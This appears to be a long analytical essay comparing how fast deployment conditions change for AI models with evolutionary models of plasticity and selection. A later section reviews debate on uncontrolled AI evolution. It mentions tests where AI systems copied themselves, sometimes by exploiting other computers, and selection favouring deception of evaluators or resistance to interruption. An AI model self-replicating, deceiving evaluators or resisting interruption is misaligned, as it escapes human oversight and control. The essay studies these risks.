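| Version 1 only | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 only | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

Training on the oldest version raised the model's success rate on that version by one percentage point but cut its success rate on version 5 by about half. Its specialisation became a handicap when conditions changed. The model trained on five versions did well on all of them and on the sixth, which it wasn't trained on.

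It also outperformed each specialist on the specialist's own version, so it showed none of the disadvantage that generalists usually have in the biological models. The comparison is not quite fair, because training on five versions gave it about five times as many examples, and Ishmam and Marino found that their method kept improving with more examples. A specialist trained on equally many examples from one version might have done better on that version.

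The experiment used small models, and the differences between versions of the sites took decades to develop on the real web. People completed 97% of the tasks on the same sites, and even the best agent fell far short of that. The experiment is therefore better evidence that narrow training makes an agent fragile than that a leading model would lose half its success rate within its service life. The most direct test would be to follow a leading model through months of real work, which no experiment described above did.

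Ishmam and Marino also trained two models on version 6 and then on version 1, as a provider might if an old design came back into use. Both did worse on version 6 than models trained only on version 6. A model that is trained further after each change can lose skills it would need if earlier conditions returned.

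## What the comparison of rates shows

How fast conditions change for deployed AI depends on what we count as a generation. A year contains about one service life of a Claude Opus model, six release intervals and 1,750 of Cursor's five-hour updates. Most of the measured changes do not repeat in cycles, so R, the number of generations per cycle, does not apply to them. The clearest exceptions are the daily, weekly and yearly rhythms of use, which seldom cause a model much trouble because each request shows what the user wants.

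### The rates side by side

The table compares each change with three possible generation lengths: a service life of 365 days, the average of 57 days between recent Opus releases, and the five hours in which Cursor could update Composer. The last three columns give R for changes that recur, and only the number of generations that pass during the change for those that don't.

| Change | Recurs? | Length | Service lives | Release intervals | Five-hour updates |
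|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day and night use | Yes | 1 day | 0.003 | 0.02 | 5 |
| Weekday and weekend use | Yes | 7 days | 0.02 | 0.12 | 34 |
| School year | Yes | 1 year | 1 | 6.4 | 1,750 |
| Withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 | No | 19 days | 0.05 | 0.33 | 91 |
| Half of OpenRouter's ten leading models by spending drop out | No | 8 weeks | 0.15 | 1 | 270 |
| MCP allows batched requests, then stops | No | 84 days | 0.23 | 1.5 | 400 |
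| Cost of a given benchmark score halves | No | 3.2 months | 0.27 | 1.7 | 470 |
| A tenth of ChatGPT's mix of uses moves | No | 6 months | 0.5 | 3.2 | 880 |
| A tool closes after a year | No | 1 year | 1 | 6.4 | 1,750 |
| Proposed delay to EU duties for high-risk uses | No | 16 months | 1.3 | 8.5 | 2,300 |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the two models withdrawn in June 2026 were Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 a few days before Fable 5 returned. Nineteen days is about 5% of a 12-month service life and a third of a release interval. By the inferred dates, no new Opus model came out during those days. Cursor could have updated Composer 91 times in the same period.

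A tool that lasts a year is available for about as long as the service life of a typical Claude model. A year is also long enough for six new Opus models, and Anthropic could train each of them on the tools then in use. Composer, updated every five hours, would go through about 1,750 checkpoints (365 × 24 / 5) in that year, so the tool is effectively permanent for any one of them.

Few companies update their models as fast as Cursor. OpenAI's API has a model name, chat-latest, that points to a recent model from ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company introduced the name on 28 May 2026 and changed the model behind it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. The gaps were 27, 43 and 62 days, an average of 44. At that rate, the model would change about eight times a year, compared with 1,750 times at Cursor's rate. Some of these changes may have replaced the model with a new one rather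 than updated it, because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July and the first GPT-6 models in September.

The service life of 365 days does not apply to people who run models on their own computers. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) tracked, for 362 days, servers that were open to the internet and ran Ollama, a program for using open-weight models. At first, the most common version changed every month or two as new ones came out. From October 2025, the most common was a version from 2024, seen between 17,900 and 37,202 times a month. These are versions of the program, not of a model, but somebody who never updates the program may well keep the same model too. If a model stays in use for three years, R for the school year falls from 1 to a third.

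### What the biological models predict

If a generation is one service life, a single set of weights goes through about 52 weekends per generation. In the model by Botero and colleagues, change that fast favours reversible plasticity when cues are good, and users' requests are nearly perfect cues. The model therefore predicts that an AI model will adjust to each request, as deployed models already do.

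An agent can have much poorer cues when it writes code without knowing which version of a library the customer has installed. Conservative bet-hedging would mean writing code that works acceptably with every version, even if it is not the best code for any of them. A cue can also stop predicting conditions. Botero and colleagues mention snowshoe hares, whose coats change colour with the season and which face strong selection as snow cover becomes less predictable.

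If a generation is instead the interval between releases, R for the school year is 6.4. In the biological model, good cues favour plasticity in development, so each new release would already be adjusted to the months ahead. Poor cues favour diversifying bet-hedging, which would mean offering several different AI models at once so that at least one suits whatever conditions follow. Providers do sell several models at once, but this is weak evidence of hedging, since customers also want a choice of price and need time to move between versions.

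With five-hour updates, R for the school year is about 1,750. That puts Composer well inside the tracking region, so its updates could follow seasonal changes.

*Reduced phenotypic plasticity evolves in less predictable environments* reports an experiment on the salt-tolerant alga *Dunaliella salina* whose results support the prediction that good cues favour plasticity. The experiment measured plasticity in features of the cells' form that earlier research had linked to salt tolerance.

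However, the exact boundaries between the regions do not carry over to AI. In the biological model, tracking fails at low R because small, random mutations add up too slowly. A provider can train a new model directly for the conditions it expects, so it might adapt fully in a single release. An Opus line with three releases in each half of the year may therefore be able to track a yearly cycle that would force a natural population to hedge. This makes tracking more likely for AI than for a natural population at the same R.

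### Shifts, trends, cycles and noise

In *Predicting adaptation and evolution of plasticity from temporal environmental change*, Gallegos, Chevin and colleagues separate four components of change: abrupt shifts, trends, cycles and noise. Theorists had mostly studied these one at a time, so the researchers built a model in which all four can act together on a trait with developmental plasticity, and ran it with daily sea temperatures from southern Australia. In their model, the predictability of conditions depends on the cycle, the noise and the lag between when an organism develops and when selection acts on it.

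AI models have a similar lag. A provider finishes training a model before releasing it and may then keep it in service for a year, so conditions during training are more like those in the first month of use than those in the last.

In *Plasticity's role in adaptive evolution depends on environmental change components*, Vinton, Gascoigne and colleagues divide environmental change differently, into its rate, variance and autocorrelation (how closely conditions at one time resemble those shortly before). This scheme suits long numerical records such as temperatures. The four components are easier to apply to AI, where many records consist of a few dates or two surveys.

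| Condition | Component | Advance warning | Response that theory favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday and weekend use | Cycle | Each request | Plasticity |
| School year | Cycle on top of a trend | Each request and the calendar | Plasticity or seasonal updates |
| Growth of agents and falling costs | Trend | Earlier growth | Tracking by new releases |
| Closure of an interface | Shift | Dated notice to developers | New software around the model |
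| Brief fashions in use | Noise | Little | Plasticity if requests are clear, hedging if not |
| Government withdrawal of a model | Two shifts, or noise if it recurs at random | None | Hedging by customers |

Trends are the largest problem for variability selection. According to the review *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, a population under gradual change stays a constant distance behind the best trait value. ChatGPT's mix of uses moved by 20 percentage points in the year to mid-2025. If that change was steady, a model that suited the mix perfectly at release would be 3 points out of date when its successor arrived after 57 days, and 20 points out of date after a year. Frequent releases can therefore keep the gap small even if every model is a specialist.

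Faster trends leave a larger gap but do not change this reasoning. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) examined conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. Writing dominated in 2023 and early 2024, but use then broadened towards conversation, reflection and personal topics. One category grew from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 46% in April and 60% in June, or ten points about every 58 days, which is roughly the time between Opus releases. The exact speed is uncertain because WildChat's users are not a representative sample of Australians.

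The market for open-weight models seems to reward tracking too. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models tended to lose share when their developers stopped improving them, and they attribute DeepSeek's long lead to its successive releases. Part of the advantage probably came from higher quality rather than a better match to current conditions. But neither explanation requires a single model to cope with conditions it was not built for.

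Flexibility is more likely to help when conditions shift abruptly. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* describes a temporary increase in plasticity after a sudden change, followed by a gradual approach to the new best value. Similarly, an AI model that can use an unfamiliar interface from its documentation may attract customers in the weeks after an old interface closes. That advantage disappears once rivals have been retrained, and it does not accumulate unless a later change restores the old interface or makes another one necessary.

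A trend can be hard to tell from part of a long cycle. Botero and colleagues note that when R is very large, their sine wave approximates a slow change in one direction. For example, the move to agents might reverse in the 2030s, but during a model's one year of service the change would still be only a trend, and the provider would have many releases in which to respond.

Fable 5's withdrawal is also hard to classify, because the same model came back but handled fewer of its usual requests. While it was withdrawn, Anthropic added a new safety classifier, a smaller model that blocks potentially harmful requests. In over 99% of cases, the classifier stopped the technique that had prompted the government's order, but it also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and those then went to Opus 4.8. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government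 standoff*, nevertheless describes the restoration as a return to the status quo from before the government intervened.

One withdrawal in a year is weak evidence of how often to expect another. If withdrawals happen at random, a single event in a year is statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 40 years to between five and six a year. Bove also reports that the Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, so conflict with the government was not confined to June. But that was a different kind of restriction, so the two events don't establish a cycle.

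If withdrawals recur, their spacing will matter. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* distinguishes white noise, which is unpredictable, from red noise, in which similar conditions tend to follow one another. A population can track red noise more easily because each set of conditions lasts longer, but red noise can either raise or lower its overall chance of survival. Similarly, if restrictions came in clusters, the first would give customers a reason to keep a second supplier ready, whereas isolated restrictions at random times would come without such warning.

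### Warnings reach developers more often than models

Companies announce most interface closures and retirements well in advance. Before retiring a model, Anthropic and OpenAI both email the customers using it. OpenAI also lets software look up a model's shutdown date, so customers can monitor these dates automatically.

In the biological model, organisms receive the cue themselves and can change their form in response. A retirement notice for an AI model goes to the people who build software around it. The notice does not change the model's weights, and the model normally has no information about it. Predictability, P, can therefore be close to 1 for a customer and close to 0 for the model that serves the customer.

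A developer can pass the retirement warning on to an AI agent. OpenAI suggests asking its agent, Codex, to move a project to the recommended replacement using OpenAI's documentation. Codex then changes the customer's code, but the retiring model is no more adaptable than before. The product as a whole adjusts, including the model, the software and the people who maintain both.

Anthropic told Opus 3 about its retirement in what the company calls a retirement interview, which it says it held to understand the model's perspective. Such an interview can't help a model prepare for new users or tools, because the model is about to leave normal service.

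Some information reaches a model only after the event. Willison (2026) published part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which includes a notice about the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension happened after Opus 5's training cutoff, and the notice lets the model answer questions about it correctly. Because the notice came after the event, it is not a cue in the biological sense. The export controls behind the suspension took effect immediately, and Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. P was practically zero for the company, its customers and its models.

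Recent API features do give cues directly to models. Since 30 October 2026, customers of OpenAI's Agents API have been able to replace the list of tools during a session. New functions become available at the next model call, so the model gets an accurate description of a tool just when it can start to use it. An experimental setting, off by default, also reminds the model of the current time at intervals. These features make plasticity more useful, because even a flexible model can't respond to a change it has no information about.

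### Much of the variation is between users

A popular model is used in thousands of different situations at once, and differences between users do not compound from generation to generation the way shared changes do. Suppose a model has 1,000 equally large customers, and each one's use typically rises or falls by 30% a month. If these changes are independent, they mostly cancel out, and total use typically varies by about 1%. If all the customers' use rises and falls together, total use typically varies by 30%.

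Even a modest correlation makes a large difference. With a correlation of ρ between any two of n customers, the typical variation in the total is

30% × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For ρ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, this is about 9.5%. Adding more customers barely reduces it further, because the remaining variation is common to all of them. Whether changes in use could drive variability selection therefore depends on how far customers' needs change together. Providers could measure this from their own records, but apparently they have not published it.

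Some recurring changes are only partly shared. *Using AI-based Learning Assistants in Higher Education* (2026) found that students used an assistant called Syntea most at around 11 a.m. and least between 2 and 5 a.m. Tuesday was the busiest day and Sunday the quietest. The daily cycle is flatter for a model used worldwide, because morning in one country is evening in another. More than half of OpenRouter's use comes from outside the United States, according to Aubakirova and colleagues. The Syntea figures also measure only how much students used the assistant, and students may ask the same kinds of questions at busy hours as at quiet ones.

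Fable 5's withdrawal was much closer to a fully shared change, because every user lost access on the same day. The closure of an interface also eventually affects all its users, but a long notice period, such as a year, lets them rewrite their software at different times.

Flexibility can still be useful because users differ, but that would be true even in a stable world. A cue that is reliable over time may still fail for some users. In mid-April, a question about tax is probably about a deadline if the user is American, but the date is a poor guide to what an Australian wants.

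### Few models compete, and few generations have passed

Selection works most reliably in large populations over many generations. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* found that, in a sample of requests to 16 families of open-weight models, the leading family received 32% of requests and the top five received 87%. Requests were about as concentrated as if they had been split evenly among 6.55 families.

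In population genetics, chance tends to outweigh selection when a type's advantage per generation is smaller than roughly one divided by the size of the population. With 6.55 competitors, that threshold is about 15%. The comparison is loose because thousands of customers choose among the models, and their individual whims largely cancel out. The chance events that matter are more often single events at a developer, such as a training run that goes badly or a release that comes a month late.

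For example, *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that the Llama models' share of tokens on the platforms it tracked peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and had fallen to zero by August, after one unsuccessful generation, Meta's Llama 4. A slight difference in flexibility between the earlier Llama models and their rivals would hardly have affected this outcome.

DeepSeek also lost share quickly. Its V3 and R1 models had up to 75.6% of tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025 and 31.1% in January 2026, apparently counting only open-weight models. By the share equation, that is an s of about 3.3 a year in favour of their rivals, more than twice the difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Aubakirova and colleagues describe a change over the same period from near-monopoly to five to seven models sharing most open-weight use. Selection was fast enough to have an effect, but a few large releases account for so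 much of the change in share that we can't attribute it to any one trait.

Companies and governments can retire or restrict models for reasons that have little to do with how well the models cope. Anthropic, for example, retires models largely by age. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic tested several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and found that they could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in the report that led to the government's order. Those models stayed in service, so the behaviour in the report does not seem to distinguish the models the government restricted from those it left alone, though this evidence comes from the affected company.

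Small advantages have also had little time to build up. Anthropic replaced its Opus model eight times from the release of Opus 3 in March 2024 to that of Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Algae took 300 to 400 generations to evolve more plasticity under fluctuating conditions. At one release every 57 days, 300 model generations would take 47 years. Cursor could complete 300 updates in nine weeks, but those updates would involve no competition between flexible and specialised types.

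Self-hosted models are more numerous, and no provider can retire them. *Ollama in the Wild* found thousands of model names on exposed servers. The tenth most common accounted for only 1.64% of sightings, and a very small model, smollm2:135m, was the most common every month from July 2025. These models look more like a natural population than the Opus line does. But sightings show which models are installed, not whether anyone finds them useful, so a common model may be one that many people tried and forgot to delete.

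### How the threshold affects the classification

The lengths in the ratio table depend on how much change we require. Our threshold, a tenth of the mix of uses, is convenient but arbitrary. The next table applies other thresholds to ChatGPT's average rate of change in the year to mid-2025. It also shows whether the weekly and school-year cycles on Claude.ai are large enough to meet each threshold. About 15 percentage points of the mix shift each weekend. Coursework fell by 7 points between November and February, but only part of that fall was seasonal.

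| Threshold | Time for ChatGPT's mix to move | Service lives | Release intervals | Weekly cycle counts? | School-year cycle counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 weeks | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes | Probably |
| 5 points | 3 months | 0.25 | 1.6 | Yes | Possibly |
| 10 points | 6 months | 0.5 | 3.2 | Yes | No |
| 20 points | 1 year | 1 | 6.4 | No | No |
| 40 points | 2 years | 2 | 13 | No | No |

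With a threshold of 2 points, conditions change before the next Opus model arrives, but with a threshold of 40, they can count as the same for a model's whole service life. At 10 points the school year no longer counts as a recurring change, and at 20 the weekend doesn't either, which leaves no measured cycle in the mix of uses to which R could apply.

How fast competition changes also depends on what counts as a change. Borri and colleagues found that 30% of the top ten models by spending on OpenRouter had dropped out after four weeks, 50% after eight and 65% after twelve. Competitive conditions therefore change in half the interval between Opus releases if losing 30% of rivals counts as new competition, and in one and a half intervals if the threshold is 65%. Leading companies drop out far more slowly, so a provider's competition is much more stable if rivals are counted as companies rather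 than models.

The most useful threshold would be the amount of change that makes a fixed model noticeably less successful. A shift of 2 points towards tasks that a model can't do may matter more than a shift of 20 points between tasks it does equally well. A provider could find this threshold by keeping one model unchanged for two years and testing it and its newest successor every month on a fresh sample of real tasks. If the gap between them widened steadily, the change would be a trend. If the gap narrowed whenever certain tasks returned, the change would be a cycle that affects performance, and the cycle's length would give a meaningful R.

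More data could change some of the rows. Several years of daily data on tasks would help separate the effect of the school year from the effect of growth in new users. A longer record of government withdrawals would show whether they recur and, if so, whether they come at random or in clusters. Interface designers have rarely restored features they removed, but if they did so repeatedly, tools would move from the list of shifts to the list of cycles. If customer records showed many businesses changing their needs in the same month, the variation would be more like a change of climate and less like the ordinary differences between users.

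## Whether AI flexibility comes from selection among models or from training and design

Even if deployment conditions fluctuated at the ideal rate for selecting flexible models, selection might not be why AI models are flexible. A company usually trains a general model on many kinds of tasks because it wants to sell one product to many kinds of customers. The model can already handle varied conditions on the day of its release, before any customer has compared it with a rival. If this fully explains the flexibility, we can learn little about its source from the number of model generations per cycle of changing conditions.

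The objection depends on four premises:

1. Training exposes a model to many different tasks and conditions.
2. This variety makes the model better at adjusting to new conditions, and does not merely add to what it has memorised.
3. Developers choose the variety because they want a general product.
4. Selection among released models adds little to the resulting flexibility.

Nobody seriously disputes that training data are varied, since a base model learns from text on almost every subject. The other premises need evidence.

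### How varied training can replace a changing environment

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps, each reducing the error on a batch of examples. Suppose the right answer is +1 in half of the examples and −1 in the other half, and a cue in the prompt shows which one applies. If the model ignores the cue, its best option is to always answer 0, which gives an average squared error of 1. Using the cue can reduce the error to 0, so training moves the weights towards using it.

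The gain from using the cue depends on how varied the examples are. If the answer is +1 in 99% of them, a fixed answer of 0.98 has an error of only 0.04, so using the cue can reduce the error by only about a twenty-fifth as much as before. The gain also depends on how reliable the cue is. In the evenly mixed examples, a cue that is right 90% of the time can reduce the error only to 0.36, and one that is right half the time is useless.

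Each prompt is like a short life under one set of conditions, and the weights are like a genotype that all these lives share. A single training batch contains many sets of conditions, so the weights never adapt to just one. In the simulations by Rago and colleagues, plasticity evolved in a single lineage for much the same reason.

In an early experiment, *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), Lange and Sprekeler tested when this kind of training produces flexible rather than fixed behaviour. They trained neural networks with a memory on families of related tasks. The weights changed slowly between episodes, while only the memory changed within an episode, so each episode served as a lifetime. They examined the effects of lifetime length, task diversity and the difficulty of learning each task.

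*Modeling Human Behavior Part I* (2022), a survey, describes a task in which an agent repeatedly chose between a safe option and a risky one. The risky option's average payoff was redrawn for every episode from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ. The safe option was better on average, so an agent could always take it and never learn anything. Trying the risky option made sense only if it had a fair chance of being better and enough of the episode remained to benefit.

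A simplified calculation shows how strongly these two factors interact. Suppose the safe option gives a reward of 0, and a single try of the risky option reveals its average reward exactly but loses 1 on average. With σ = 2, the risky option is better in 31% of episodes, and being able to switch to it adds an average of about 0.40 per later choice, so trying it is worthwhile if an episode has at least four choices. With σ = 0.5, the risky option is better in only 2.3% of episodes, the benefit falls to about 0.004 per later choice, and an episode needs about 237 choices. Reducing the variation between tasks to a quarter therefore makes the required episode about sixty times as long.

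The trained agents reproduced the mathematically best strategy, learning within an episode when that was worthwhile and otherwise using fixed behaviour. Lange and Sprekeler also found that small changes in task diversity or lifetime could abruptly switch the best strategy between learning and fixed behaviour. The pattern resembles the biological one, but it arose from training, without rival agents competing in a market.

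Transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can store information in their weights during training (in-weights learning). They can also perform a new task from examples in the prompt without changing their weights (in-context learning). *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025) compares in-weights learning to genetic encoding and in-context learning to plasticity.

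Predictability over different timescales helps determine whether organisms evolve fixed or plastic traits, and the experiments confirmed that it also predicts how transformers learn. The paper also discusses genetic assimilation, which suggests that a model might lose some flexibility if its training tasks later stopped varying.

These results support the premise that varied training makes models flexible, but only for the kinds of variation that training includes. The web agents that Ishmam and Marino trained on five versions of a site also did well on a sixth version, but the models that Cipollone and colleagues tested failed to connect a library's version number with the right functions.

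### Why training can be faster than selection by deployment

*The Information-Theoretic Imperative and Compression Efficiency* (Dittrich and Kinne, 2025) offers an explanation of why varied conditions favour general rules. A model can often rely on a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer only under some conditions. Whenever conditions reverse the pattern, the model needs extra information to correct its predictions. Dittrich and Kinne call this extra information an "exception tax" and argue that it grows roughly in proportion to the number of reversals. A rule that holds under all the conditions may take more information to represent at first, but it needs no exceptions, so after enough reversals it requires less information in total.

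Suppose a general rule becomes worthwhile once it replaces 20 exceptions. If a relevant reversal happened once every six months in deployment, that would take ten years, but training could include 20 reversals in a single batch.

Dittrich and Kinne point out that evolution shapes brains over evolutionary time, while optimisation shapes artificial networks on computational timescales. They also treat deliberately altered training examples as engineered shifts in conditions. If their argument is right, varied training can push models towards general rules in weeks, while selection by deployment would take years. But the argument is a theoretical synthesis, and they propose experiments that could refute it. It also holds only if the shifts in training resemble those the model meets later. Developers can give a model practice with unfamiliar tools, but not with tools that haven't been invented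 yet.

### Selection among training methods

A model's flexibility at release could still result from market selection among earlier models. Similarly, a foal can stand soon after birth, before selection has acted on it, but that ability owes much to selection among its ancestors.

Developers may want a general product because general products have sold well. If companies that trained narrow models lost customers and others copied the broader approach, the market selected a training method. Every later model would then be flexible before release, partly because of that selection. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the technologist Eric Drexler, who says selection in AI development acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures rather than on whole systems that must struggle to survive.

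A training method can outlast several models, so selection among methods works on a longer timescale. If a method stays in use for three years, a yearly cycle gives an R of one third, compared with about 6 for successive Opus releases. Each method would have to produce good models through three cycles, so selection would favour methods that produce flexible models or that developers can adjust quickly.

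*Evolution is dumb and slow, right?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that design and selection are not alternatives. Whatever algorithm produces code, some code becomes more common than other code, and no designer can replace this process with a better algorithm. The essay is right that design does not abolish selection, but it gives no rate of selection and does not show that code spreads because of inherited differences in flexibility.

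The objection is therefore strong against the idea that competition among individual models made them flexible, but weaker against the idea that slow selection among training methods did. To tell how much the market contributed, we would need to know which methods companies abandoned, and whether they did so because customers left or because another method did better in their own tests.

### The dispute over natural selection among AI systems

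Researchers also disagree about whether AI systems undergo natural selection in any important sense. Most of this debate is about selfishness and human control, but the arguments apply to flexibility too.

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition among AI systems meets the conditions for natural selection, because there are many systems, they differ in success, and developers keep and copy some of their features more than others. In later lecture slides, Hendrycks (2024) argues that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and may be a dominant force in AI development, so future AI agents will have selfish tendencies. Companies and governments would drive the process by adopting whichever agents help them beat their rivals.

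Under this argument, selection among AI systems could run much faster than biological evolution because companies can copy software almost instantly. But fast copying alone doesn't make selection fast, since a company can make a million identical copies of a model in a day without adding any variation for selection to act on.

Boudry and Friederich (*The Selfish Machine?*, 2025) accept that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection but argue that Hendrycks infers too much from this. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat natural selection as a matter of degree. They consider AI development far from the typical case because companies borrow ideas from one another, redesign systems in large leaps and deliberately choose what to keep. Borrowing also makes it harder to say which lineage a trait belongs to.

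Boudry and Friederich consider domestication a better comparison. Breeders control which dogs reproduce, and many breeds have become obedient and less aggressive as a result, although dog evolution meets the same minimal conditions as wolf evolution. Domestication does not guarantee safety, because people have also bred fighting dogs and could develop AI weapons. Competition can favour safe or dangerous traits. It helped make flying safer, for instance, because passengers and regulators demanded safety.

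A breeder can keep a trait that brings no immediate advantage. An AI developer could likewise continue to train flexible models while conditions are stable, to prepare for the next change. Flexibility would then survive stable periods long enough to eliminate it in a natural population.

Boudry and Friederich hold that AI systems could develop selfish drives if they competed and reproduced without human control for many generations. Boudry's later essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026) mentions thousands of generations of blind selection, while another later essay of his, *What Does AI Want?*, mentions millions of rounds. A thousand generations would take 156 years at one release every 57 days, but only 208 days at one update every five hours. A million would take about 570 years at the five-hour rate, but less than two years if agents copied themselves once a minute. The argument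 is reassuring about commercial releases for a long time to come, but much less so about fast, uncontrolled copying.

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels are more worried. Their *Evolvable AI* (2026) warns that AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can evolve may emerge soon. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people control reproduction and set the criteria for success, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises without that control. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, they expect this evolution to be fast because an AI system could pass on what it has learned and improve its descendants by design, without waiting for useful random mutations.

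Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with domestication is too comforting. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which may help it escape human control, while farmers bred animals for traits such as milk or fur colour, which gave the animals no such help. Boudry replies that chess programs have become far better than people at chess without becoming harder to control. The example shows that ability in one task need not make a program try to escape, but a chess program can do far less than an agent that can write and run software.

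Müller and colleagues also disagree with Boudry about decentralised development. They think many people copying and modifying open-weight models looks more like an ecosystem than a breeding programme. Boudry replies that thousands of farmers and dog owners also made separate choices, and that varied preferences make it less likely that one type will prevail. His comparison fairly describes models that people choose to copy, but it wouldn't apply to a system that spread without their consent.

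The Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system in which coding agents modify themselves, shows how unclear the boundary is between an ecosystem and breeding. Müller and colleagues see it as a step towards an ecosystem because it explores new designs without a fixed end point. Boudry classifies it as breeding because programming tests set by people largely determine which agents produce offspring. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that the distinction will remain difficult to use in regulation until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They recommend assessing the whole system around a model, since that system may be able to evolve even if the model alone can't.

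In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues urge caution in predicting timing because companies disclose little and AI progress may accelerate itself. They cite tests in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, in some cases by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that evolution did not cause this behaviour, but argue that the behaviour makes uncontrolled evolution possible. The tests are good evidence that AI systems can copy themselves. To show evolution, an experiment would also have to find inherited differences that made some copies spread more than others over repeated rounds of copying.

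The title of a 2026 paper by the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, attributes the danger to something other than the trait at the centre of Hendrycks's argument. Pilgrim and colleagues list them among those who warn that AI may begin to evolve in uncontrolled ways. If the danger does not depend on selfish drives, it may not need the many generations those drives would take to develop. In the simulated market with token charges, for example, accuracy collapsed after about two and a half replacements of the population. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the outcome resembled selfish behaviour, although no agent was pursuing its own interest.

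### AIs that design their successors

The distinction between selection and design becomes less clear if AI systems design their successors. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this case. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but an AI could design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents possible designs as an infinite tree in which development never returns to an earlier design.

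Each program m has a probability Qₙₘ of proposing program n as its successor. People decide how much computing power to give its descendants, and this amount is its fitness, fₘ. If yₘ(t) is the amount of program m in generation t, then the amount of program n in the next generation is

yₙ(t + 1) = Σ Qₙₘ · fₘ · yₘ(t)

where the sum covers every program m. People control f but not Q, so the model combines AI design with human selection. In the terms used by Müller and colleagues, this is still a breeder scenario.

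Long-term success depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, which is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the ordinary average fitness of a program's descendants in each generation. A program that does poorly itself can therefore found the winning lineage if it designs good successors.

This matters for flexibility because a lineage can cope with changing conditions even if none of its members can. The earlier specialist multiplies by 1.6 in the right conditions and 0.5 in the wrong ones, while the generalist always multiplies by 1.0. If every specialist designs half of its successors for each condition, its lineage multiplies by an average of 1.05 per generation and eventually replaces the generalist's. If good forecasts let it design 80% of them for the right condition, the average rises to 1.38. Successor design can therefore favour bet-hedging or tracking over flexible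 individuals.

Fitness in Harris's model does not have to increase. If each program in a single line of descent designs a slightly worse one, people have no alternative to select, and fitness can fall to zero. Harris proves that fitness converges to the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself. A company that keeps its old checkpoints has a similar safeguard.

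The model also shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness, selection by people increases deception along with real ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power according to performance on objective tasks instead of human judgement. That might reduce the reward for deception, but it would work only if the tasks measured what people wanted.

Harris counts time in generations, and his main results concern the very long run. We can use the share equation to estimate a rough rate. A lineage that grows 5% per generation while its rival stays the same size needs about 94 generations to rise from 1% to half of the population. That is nearly 15 years at one release every 57 days, but about three months if AIs design new successors every day. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs, so we can't use it to estimate how much borrowing between lineages would weaken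 selection.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Several possible findings could all appear to support variability selection in AI, though they would support different claims.

To show that selection produces flexibility, we would need evidence that models or training methods differ in flexibility, that changing conditions favour the more flexible ones, and that their successors inherit the difference. Flexibility would also have to increase as a result, over several swings in conditions and by more than it did among developers who did not respond to the market. Finding that models are flexible at release would not be enough, because varied training can produce flexible models without such competition. The training experiments make it hard to argue that selection among individual models produces flexibility, though selection among training methods still might.

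A more modest possibility is that **selection keeps flexibility that design produced**. On this view, however the first flexible models arose, developers would replace them with cheaper or more specialised ones if changing conditions did not keep making flexibility valuable. The best evidence would be a trend towards narrower models in stable markets but not in unstable ones. Lo and Zhao's model gives a reason to doubt this possibility, because learning by poorly adapted rivals reduces the advantage that selection can act on.

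Showing that **selection favours goal-directedness** would require much more. A versatile model can do many tasks, while a goal-directed one keeps pursuing an aim when circumstances change or something gets in the way. Boudry also distinguishes the persistent drives of evolved animals from the narrow, context-dependent goals that people give to software. Customers may well prefer an agent that persists with a task they have set, but that would be evidence of selection for persistence on the customer's behalf, not for aims of the model's own, such as avoiding retirement.

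To separate the traits, researchers would have to compare models that are equally versatile but differ in how persistently they pursue goals, and show that the more persistent ones gained users or left more successors. Even this might not show which trait was selected for. In the simulated markets, accuracy and the number of tokens an agent wrote had a correlation of 0.82, so selection for short answers also reduced accuracy. If success at long tasks were similarly linked to resisting interruption, customers who chose models for that success could also select for the resistance without wanting it.

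### A test using abrupt changes

If flexibility helps during change but has a disadvantage in calm periods, specialised models should lose share after an abrupt change and regain it when conditions settle. Researchers could test this in four steps:

1. Measure how well each model handles unfamiliar conditions before the change, and classify it as flexible or specialised on that basis.
2. Choose abrupt changes with known dates, such as major new versions of programming libraries, and track use from the announcement onwards, because some customers switch early.
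3. Compare models of similar price and quality in a market where customers choose them by name.
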